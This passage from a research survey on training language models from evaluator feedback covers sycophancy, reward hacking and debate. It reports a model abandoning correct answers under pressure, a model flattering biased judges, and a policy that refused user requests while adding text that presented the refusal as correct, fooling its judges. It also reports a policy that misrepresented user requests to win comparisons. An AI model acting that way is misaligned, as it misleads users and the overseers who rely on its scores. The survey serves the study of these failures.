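The improvement over the draft then splits into three terms:

$$a_{\text{revise}} - a_{\text{draft}} = (a_{\text{fresh}} - a_{\text{draft}}) + (a_{\text{empty}} - a_{\text{fresh}}) + (a_{\text{revise}} - a_{\text{empty}}).$$

The first term is the gain from having the second model solve the problem again, the second is the effect of the revision prompt and the draft's format, and the third is the effect of the draft's content.

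On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini got 33.3% right alone, and Gemini Flash raised that to 87.4% by revising GPT-4o mini's answers. But Gemini got 89.9% without any draft and 90.4% with an empty one. The 54.1-point improvement therefore consists of 56.6 points from solving the problems again, 0.5 from the prompt and format, and −3.0 from the draft's content, which isn't a significant effect.

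On programming problems, an empty draft improved on a fresh answer by 25.9 points with one pair of models and 42.9 with another, perhaps because a code-shaped stub led the second model to submit a complete program in the right format. Real drafts from the weaker model were significantly worse than empty ones. When Ning and colleagues swapped the models' roles, the strong model's drafts usually helped the weaker model. Whether to show the policy an earlier attempt therefore depends partly on how good that attempt is.

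This design isolates the content of a draft, but a developer who collects critiques also needs to know what they add. The simplest control is to have the same model revise the same draft without critiques. A stricter control is to replace each critique with one written for a different draft, as Kim and colleagues did when they trained a critic.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used the simpler control. They planted an error in each of 2,000 answers, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and had two models revise the answers with and without simulated user feedback. They also used 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

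| Reviser and source of feedback | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real users | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real users | 26% | 53% |

A second try with feedback did better than a second try without it in every case. But most of Gemini's success on planted errors came from the second try alone, so a study without this control would have greatly overstated the effect of feedback.

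The advantage of feedback often reversed when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. When the feedback was real, it preferred the version made without feedback for both revisers. It preferred the version made with feedback only for Qwen's revisions of planted errors.

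A revision made without feedback may be the better one if it also fixed the problem and improved something else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. With planted errors, the judge preferred that revision in 54.6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% for Qwen. With real feedback, the figures were 34% and 54%. So the judge often missed a correction when it wasn't told what to look for.

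The evidence is weaker for real users. A person checked a sample of the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real feedback may be reasonable choices.

### Why the results differ

Revision seems to work better when the policy can use the feedback it receives. The models in the two July studies were small and not specifically trained to revise, whereas Snell and colleagues trained theirs to do so. Training with SCoRe also led a model that had made its answers worse on the second attempt to improve them instead.

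The feedback must also contain information the model doesn't already have. Self-criticism in Mirzaei's experiment provided no outside information. Verma's small models received some from test output but apparently couldn't use it. Yen and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models on specialist tasks, where only critiques based on the grading rubric did much better than independent attempts. The annotators in the span-feedback study likewise told Llama which passages they disliked and why.

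If a policy revises at inference, the developer has to run every round each time a user asks something. In training, the developer runs the rounds once, and the user then gets a single attempt. The scarce resource in training is more likely to be the evaluators' time. Three evaluators read six texts in total whether they compare two attempts or criticise a draft and then judge one revision, but revision also requires them to write critiques and come back for a second session.

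Anchoring may even be an advantage in training. A policy that stays close to a bad attempt at inference is likely to fail again, but when the two responses in a preference pair are close, the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. This would explain why minimal edits made useful training data in the span-feedback study and CLAIR, while small models did better at inference by starting over. However, no experiment has tested both effects on the same policy and prompts.

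### How far this applies to contested outputs

None of these studies selected outputs because evaluators disagreed about them. The mathematics and programming experiments had known answers or tests, and the evaluators in the ILR study were unreliable because they made mistakes. The results are therefore fairly relevant when two evaluators disagree because one has missed a wrong figure, and the developer can then pass the correction to the policy. If one evaluator wants candour and another wants brevity, repeated sampling has no right answer to converge on, and replacing training examples would fill the dataset with answers that suit whoever compared them.

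Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that reflected personal taste, such as a user's complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as applicable to every user who asks the same question, and the researchers kept only that part. The same filter would probably remove many of the critiques that make an output contested.

The span-feedback study is the most relevant because its annotators disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47 for which answer was better, and annotators almost never marked the same passages. But each rewrite followed one annotator's feedback, so the policy never had to reconcile feedback from two annotators. The researchers also labelled every rewrite as better than the version before it without asking anyone to check. In the business-plan example, evaluator 3 might mark a long account of the plan's flaws as too wordy.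 The shortened version would then automatically become the preferred output, even though evaluator 1 liked that passage best. Annotators also marked passages they liked, but on average only one for every two answers, so these marks would do little to protect passages that other people liked.

A developer could fix this by having all three evaluators compare the draft with its revision. If they all prefer the revision, the pair is probably more informative than two separate reviews, because the policy can learn from it how to shorten the text while keeping the findings. If they disagree again, the developer only has another contested pair.

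Until someone tests both protocols on such outputs, the quality of the draft is a reasonable guide to which one to use. Revision is probably better when the draft review is based on a correct understanding of the plan and the evaluators ask for specific things the policy couldn't have known they wanted. When the review is based on a misunderstanding of the plan, the results on anchoring favour a fresh attempt, at least for weaker models.

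## What the policy learns about being contradicted

Training on contested outputs can change how a policy responds when someone disputes its answer. Suppose a founder reads a frank review of their business plan and replies that the sales forecast is fine. The policy can withdraw the criticism, maintain it, or soften it. The right response depends on whether the forecast is sound. Withdrawing a mistaken criticism is a correction, but withdrawing a correct one because the founder objected is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or pleasing someone at the expense of accuracy.

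In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models and had a judge model sort the 32,340 replies. The models kept the original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%. A third of the replies included an apology, but 59% of those still kept the claim, so an apology is a poor sign that a model has yielded. Softened claims are also hard to identify. Two experts who sorted a sample of replies into the four categories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54), and most of their disagreements were about how far a claim had changed.

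### Four outcomes after criticism

When answers are clearly right or wrong, a right answer can stay right or become wrong after criticism, and a wrong answer can be corrected or stay wrong. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right and then receives criticism of every answer. It changes 8% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong ones.

| Before criticism | After criticism | Questions |
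|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | 56 |
| Right | Right | 644 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 240 |

The policy now has 704 right answers, a net gain of four from 116 changes in correctness. A policy that repaired four answers and lost none would have the same final accuracy, but it would keep every right answer when a user challenged it. To tell the two policies apart, a developer needs to count regressive flips (changes from right to wrong) separately from repairs.

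The same rates do more harm to a more accurate policy. If 900 answers were right at first, the policy would lose 72 and repair 20, leaving 848 right. To keep criticism from lowering accuracy, the repair rate must be at least 2.3 times the loss rate when 70% of first answers are right, and at least nine times the loss rate when 90% are.

### How each protocol could teach these responses

In revision data, criticism is nearly always followed by a change, because evaluators write critiques when they have complaints and developers tend to keep the records in which the revision succeeded. If the draft changes in 95% of records, a policy that imitates them could learn to change its answer about 95% of the time after criticism, even when the criticism is wrong. This can happen only if the critique is in the prompt during training. A policy trained to write the revision from the original prompt alone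 gets no direct training in how to respond to criticism.

In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained only on hostile feedback could learn that criticism means "change the answer". Their main experiments don't isolate this effect, but one result is consistent with it. Across several supervised fine-tuning runs, stronger fine-tuning made the model correct more wrong answers but also change more right answers to wrong ones, and in the strongest run the second kind of change was more common.

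Revision training can also teach a policy to stick to its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to two attempts, the policy learned to leave most of its answers unchanged. Conflicting critiques may teach a policy to hedge, since vague answers draw fewer objections, but this is an inference rather than a finding.

Comparison data can teach a model to yield when challenged, even if the data contain no challenges. Evaluators may prefer answers that agree with the user, or the preferred answers may come from a model that yields easily. Researchers have partly tested the first mechanism and directly tested the second. Comparison data can also teach hedging. The neutral model trained as a baseline for PlurPO learned to avoid taking sides, though it was tested on users' first messages rather than on later challenges.

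### Rewarding each outcome separately

ReCrit is a form of reinforcement learning that gives each of the four outcomes its own reward:

1. The policy answers a scientific question several times.
2. Each answer receives a reply that disputes it, asks for a check or supports it. The method chooses the type at random, and the replies contain no information about the question.
3. The policy answers again.
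4. A judge marks both answers. Wrong to right earns 1, right to right earns 0.6, wrong to wrong earns −0.1 and right to wrong earns −1.
5. The rewards go into group-relative training, mainly of the second answer.

The tone of the reply is random, so the policy can't use it to decide whether to change its answer. The table shows the results as Xu and colleagues added parts of the method to Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over three benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science, and each column gives a share of all questions.

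| Version | Right at first | Repaired | Lost | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.29% | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.86% | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Separate rewards for the outcomes | 45.91% | 7.54% | 3.33% | 50.12% |
| Adjusted sizes for those rewards | 46.14% | 7.27% | 2.17% | 51.24% |
| More weight on the second answer | 46.57% | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
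| A separate model gives the final answer | 46.63% | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased repairs and losses by about the same amount, so the policy changed its answers more often without gaining from it. With separate rewards, repairs grew much faster than losses. On the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the full method raised accuracy after criticism from 38.15% to 51.49%.

The full system (last row) has the highest accuracy, but it also loses more right answers than the untrained model. It loses about 9.8% of the answers that were right at first, compared with 5.9% for the untrained model and 3.6% for the version without the separate model (second-to-last row). The full system repairs about 25% of wrong answers, and the version without the separate model repairs about 15%. If those rates held for the policy with 700 right answers out of 1,000, the full system would gain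 only seven answers, while the simpler version would gain 20. So the simpler version may be the better choice for a policy that is usually right.

The separate model reads the question and the candidate answers and reasons about them again, so some of its contribution may come from solving the problem a second time. Ning and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of revision itself.

When the method compares attempts within a group, these rewards can discourage the policy from keeping a right answer. If three of four attempts go from wrong to right and the fourth keeps a right answer, the average reward is 0.9. The fourth attempt falls below that average, so training discourages it. Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.48% to 5.09% of questions, but a penalty of 0.4 sharply reduced repairs and increased losses.

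Real critiques contain reasons, so the policy should also learn to yield when those reasons are good. It can't learn this from uninformative replies. For a business-plan review, a developer could use the four outcomes only for checkable claims, such as whether the sales forecast exceeds the size of the market.

### Preference training as the source

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this should happen. They start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift,

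$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ the reward and $\eta$ the strength of optimisation. When a user states a false belief, training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{\eta r}$ is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward one point higher than every correcting answer. With $\eta = 1$, agreement rises to 54%, and with $\eta = 2$ it rises to 76%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, $\eta = 1$ would raise that to 2.7%, so a biased reward does the most damage where the model was already unsure.

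The bias in the reward depends on the average log-odds with which evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, not on how many comparisons the agreeing answer wins. For example, if 60% of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer in nine of ten pairs and 99% prefer the correction in the other, the average is negative, so the reward favours correction.

To check the theory, Shapira and colleagues had models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others as the number of answers grew. The theory's main strength is that it predicts whether agreement will rise or fall on a given prompt. But the rewards favoured correction on most prompts, so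 preference training needn't increase sycophancy overall.

The paper also conjectures that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in it. If so, a founder shouldn't be the only evaluator of reviews of their own plan. The paper proposes subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, but doesn't test its version of this penalty.

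### Evidence from earlier stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this account on three open model families whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measure whether a model abandons a right answer after a rebuttal, agrees with a user's opinions, or avoids challenging a user who asks for advice. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the checkpoint after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

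Their strongest point is that later training can't be the main source of behaviour a model already shows. However, the 92% figure makes the earlier stages look somewhat more important than they are. A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50% on the opinion benchmark. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so after fine-tuning it was 83% as far above 50% as it was after preference training.

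Models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so preferences may have influenced fine-tuning indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared training datasets by how strongly each one activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning, but preferred answers also scored higher than the answers they were paired with. Models learn from that difference during preference training, so the analysis doesn't rule out preference training as a source of sycophancy.

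Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the dispute comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. They examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. For each question they calculated the model's lead,

$$\log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}),$$

and how much of it a user's suggestion removed. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion removes the whole lead.

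Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, a log-probability lead of 1.1. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 changes the answer. If later training raises the model's probability for its own answer to 0.98 and lowers the other to 0.01, the lead becomes 4.6 and the same suggestion no longer changes the answer. A count of changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic, although the suggestion still reduces the lead by 2. The larger lead also makes the model's wrong answers harder to correct. In these lineages, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty.

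Using this measure, Yao and colleagues found that models begin to weigh sources by credibility in pretraining, but begin to give way in conversation in post-training. When a prompt contained someone's claim about the answer, even base models, which had only learned to predict text, gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. In 196 of 200 comparisons between sources or wordings, the same one had more influence on a base model and its final version. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave up right answers more often than its base did. If the user named a different answer, post-trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, and several did so almost as readily when their original answer had a large lead.

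This distinction is the study's most useful contribution, because researchers had been measuring two different behaviours and reaching different conclusions about them. The study mainly covers models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, measures only which letter they choose, and could test only three base models in conversation.

### Yielding learned from neutral pairs

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that preference training can teach a model to yield when challenged, even if the training data contains almost no challenges. Blank, Ying and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that all their models initially answered correctly, then challenged its answers in eleven ways. The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

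Half the DPO pairs had a preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B yields about 22 times as often as the smaller model. Training on these pairs alone produced a yielding rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, produced a rate of 0.6%.

The reversal is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it changed only the direction of preference and kept the prompts and answers the same. In the full dataset, the researchers found just 11 examples of a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving up a right answer. The preferred answers were no more agreeable than the others (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing 60,000 suspect pairs hardly helped, so the cause seems to be spread across the data.

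Blank and colleagues then trained 15 more models on answers from other pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' yielding rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models yielded. Larger models also tend to yield more, so part of this correlation may reflect other differences in ability. Training models to imitate only the preferred answers raised yielding less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO.

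Blank's and Yang's results for OLMo 3 7B seem to conflict. In the rebuttal test by Yang and colleagues, the rate at which the model changed its position rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% after DPO. Their test used a sequence of increasingly strong arguments, so the rate was already high before DPO. Blank's short objections left much more room for an increase. The difference in starting rates probably explains some of the gap, though nobody ran both tests under the same conditions.

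All three studies that tested Tülu 3 in conversation found that its preference training slightly reduced yielding. Its developers had taken answers for this training from a varied pool of models. When Blank's group instead trained the fine-tuned version on pairs from the two Qwen models, its yielding rate more than doubled. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce yielding, and the choice of models that write the answers has a large effect.

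If one policy writes both independent attempts, both have the same tendency to yield when contradicted, so this mechanism should have little effect unless evaluators favour agreement. If a stronger model revises the policy's draft, as GPT-4 Turbo did in CLAIR, the policy could learn the reviser's habits even when every revision looks fine. A developer who uses an outside reviser should first test how often it gives up right answers under pressure.

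### Making the policy ignore the pressure

One remedy is to train the policy to answer as it would have if nobody had tried to influence it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then fine-tuned it to give the same answer when the prompt also said that the user favoured a wrong one. A second version trains the model to reproduce its internal activations on the plain question instead of its words.

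Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally on Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the version that trains on words did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Because the model supplies its own targets, the developer doesn't need a dataset of approved answers. Fine-tuning on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo generally worked less well. DPO with the same model's answers was very effective on the smallest Gemma model but did worst on Gemini.

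If the policy gets the plain question wrong, training it to be consistent reinforces the error. In the example with 1,000 questions, a perfectly consistent policy would keep its 700 right answers and correct none of its wrong ones. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to ignore too much, which would be a serious problem with contested outputs, where an evaluator's objection may contain something the policy needs to know. Their test put the user's suggestion in the first prompt, not after an answer. If Yao's group is right that yielding to a suggestion in the prompt and yielding to one after an answer have different origins, success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

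### Telling the policy who is judging

Another remedy is to keep using evaluators even if some are biased, but describe the bias to the policy. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, this is replaced with a description of a better evaluator than any used in training.

One experiment tested this with one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the simulated evaluator was swayed, which the prompt stated. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

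Wrong agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. It was 47.6% with randomly shuffled descriptions, so the improvement came from matching each description to the right reward. The method worked in only six of nine training runs, and the other three remained about as sycophantic as before.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, and asked for unbiased writing at test time. A judge model rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The original Llama model, before this fine-tuning, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore prevented only part of the damage from the biased data, so it is better to avoid that data when possible.

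For contested outputs, the descriptions could state what each evaluator values. The policy might then learn that evaluator 1 rewards candour and evaluator 2 rewards warmth, instead of an average of the two. The developer could then ask for a review that would satisfy a careful evaluator who values both. This proposal goes well beyond the experiments, which used simple outputs and exact descriptions. Real evaluators may not describe their standards accurately, and the results with shuffled labels show that wrong descriptions are no better than none.

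## When the policy learns to satisfy the evaluator

Sycophancy is one form of reward hacking, which means raising an evaluator's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Training rewards a policy for its evaluators' scores, so the policy learns whatever raises them, including ways that don't improve its answers. Reward hacking can happen under either protocol.

### Why the score and the quality come apart

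*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Noise averages out over many prompts, but a bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

Suppose a judge adds two points to any business-plan review that includes a claim of thoroughness. The policy writes three frank reviews without the claim, and each deserves and gets a 7. It also writes a shallower review that deserves a 6 but gets an 8 because it includes the claim. Group-relative training gives each frank review a coefficient of −0.58 and the shallow one a coefficient of 1.73, so it reinforces the worst of the four.

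Early in training, score and quality usually rise together because the policy has real faults to fix. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), true quality usually peaks and then falls as optimisation continues. One reason may be that a judge's mistakes carry over from prompt to prompt better than knowledge does. A judge that overrates claims of thoroughness will do so in every review, whereas the reasons one business plan will fail may not apply to the next.

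Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found some evidence for this in mathematics. When they cut the training data to a fifth, a policy trained on known answers lost much of its reward on new problems, while one trained on a judge's verdicts lost less. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to solve the problems.

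To observe this process, Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and separately recorded the judge's score without the bonus. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers. Four of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained model at the kind of task they had trained on. This damage remained even though the bonus was all or nothing and so should have mattered less as more answers earned it.

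Difficult prompts may increase the risk. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that policies exploited a judge's flaws only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. With eight attempts and a reward of 0 or 1, a lone success is weighted 2.65 in the training update, whereas six successes are weighted 0.58 each. A rule that requires every evaluator's approval makes contested prompts hard in this sense, because few attempts will pass.

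### Revising for the same judge

Under revision, reward hacking can occur without any training. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated this with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications:

1. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acting as the judge, scores an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and gives feedback.
2. The same model, acting as the author, rewrites the essay.
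3. The judge and author repeat these steps for five rounds.
4. People with a background in the humanities score every version using the same rubric. Three of them grade each version, and none of them sees two versions from the same series.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. As the rounds went on, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the graders agreed with the judge that the essays improved steadily. In depth, detail and style, they saw either no further gain after the first round or a decline in the last few.

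A second copy of the judge saw one version at a time and none of the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore depended on something in the revision process, not only on using a model as the judge.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could each see. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. Each combination had only 23 series of essays, so a gap that wasn't significant could still be real. Even so, the finding is another reason to bring in evaluators who haven't seen the earlier drafts or critiques.

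GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later versions were rising. This suggests that the problem may be smaller in stronger models, but there doesn't seem to be a published replication with newer models and human graders. The closest recent evidence is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on self-improving agents. In one case, an optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation included vocabulary the judge favoured. The score rose although the explanations were no better.

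Quality can fall over several rounds without reward hacking, because errors in earlier drafts can also lower it, as *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports for GPT-OSS-20B. To diagnose reward hacking, a developer needs to see the evaluator's score rise or hold steady while quality falls.

### Judges that reason before they score

A better judge might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with general user requests, whose answers no program can check. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained policies on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps of group-relative reinforcement learning, and had the reference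 judge score the policies along the way.

Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. In every row, the policies eventually got high scores from the judge that trained them.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, 14B, given a rubric for each request | 0.90 | Much the same |
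| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Much the same |
| Reasoning, 8B, taught on the reference judge's full reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but the fall still happened. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either. Before policy training, the second and fourth judges agreed with the reference judge about equally well, so a developer couldn't have used the level of agreement to predict which one the policies would exploit.

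The result in the last row is not reliable evidence of success. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then shot up. When the researchers read 100 outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B policy, they found that it consistently refused users' requests and added text that presented the refusal as correct. The policy had learned to deceive the reference judge also, although it had never trained on that judge's verdicts. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against this behaviour, but the judge still didn't detect it.

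The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative writing part, this small policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below o3. Policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower.

### Are comparisons safer than critiques?

An evaluator who writes a critique states what they want, so the policy can adapt to it within a few rounds. A policy trained on comparisons needs many prompts and updates to learn what wins, but it can also find weaknesses in the evaluators' judgment that no evaluator would have thought to mention.

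In a preliminary experiment with mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues found that the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time, with the number of judgments matched. Comparison might have protected the judge, because a correct solution could expose the fault in a wrong one. But they found that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and that comparison trained the policy towards those preferences more efficiently.

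Liu and colleagues also trained policies with judges that compare two answers. As before, the reference judge's scores fell for the policy trained without a reasoning judge, while the policy trained with one learned to deceive the reference judge. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with a reasoning judge scored 90.8% for creative writing and 86.2% for difficult prompts, compared with 39.1% on difficult prompts for the policy trained on individual scores. The comparison-trained policy sometimes misrepresented the user's request to make the other answer look worse, a tactic that only helps when answers are compared. Its training also matched the benchmark's format, and its judge was larger, so the judging format may explain only part of the difference.

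These results don't establish that comparison is always riskier. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, analyses reward hacking through training, selection among outputs and revised prompts, and argues that no ranking of the three holds in general. The outcome depends on where the evaluator's errors lie and which outputs each method can reach. Suppose evaluator 3 overrates very short reviews. If the policy never writes one unprompted, comparisons can't reward it, but the critique "too long" could produce one in a round or two. If evaluator 3 is swayed by confident wording without realising it, it won't ask for such wording in a critique, but some attempts will happen to use it and win their comparisons.

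The rule for combining verdicts also affects how much the policy gains by flattering one evaluator. If flattery raises evaluator 2's score from 3 to 9, the average over three evaluators rises by two points with the others' scores unchanged. If the combined score is instead the lowest of the three, it rises only if evaluator 2 gave the lowest score, and then at most to the next-lowest. Using the lowest score therefore protects against a weakness that one evaluator has, but not against one they all share.

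### Adding an opponent

Debate combines the two protocols. Two models argue before a judge, who reads their criticisms of each other and decides which one is right. Proponents hope that each model will point out what a biased or careless judge would miss.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compares debate with one-sided persuasion. The questions were about short stories that the models could read, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. In a debate, two copies of Llama 3 8B defended different answers over two turns. In consultancy, the one-sided version, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The researchers used a variant of DPO to train both kinds of model to convince the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo.

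As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training the consultants to persuade had no clear effect on accuracy. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' success also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned to exploit quirks of their own judge.

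The criticism in the debates seems to have contributed little. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's argument | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain came from the judge hearing both sides. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, led to equally accurate verdicts. The judge depended on the debaters for its evidence, so these results may not apply where the judge can already see all the evidence.

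Kenton and colleagues tested debate where nothing is hidden from the judge, as part of group training at Google DeepMind. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, which they kept out of training except in one reference run. Their procedure was:

1. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, writes a critique of at most 50 to 150 words.
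3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's answer is right.
4. The solution's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critique's reward is $1 - r$. Both update the policy, while the judge never changes.

Without a critic, the judge's votes became steadily more favourable, while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the right answers. The reference run, trained on known answers, reached 77.3%. The two-point difference between the peaks is small, and the statistical test probably overstates its certainty because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. The stability matters more because, on a task with no known answers, a developer can't tell when quality has peaked and training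 should stop.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still did better than no debate, and adding a third turn in which the policy answered the critique helped further. Accuracy with the weakened judge and three turns nearly matched accuracy with the normal judge and two turns. The third turn showed no benefit in preliminary tests with the normal judge.

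Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate without training and found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. Debate improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds that debate helps only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the benefit Kenton and colleagues found for a weak judge, because their judge was a fairly capable model with restricted reasoning, and they trained the debaters.

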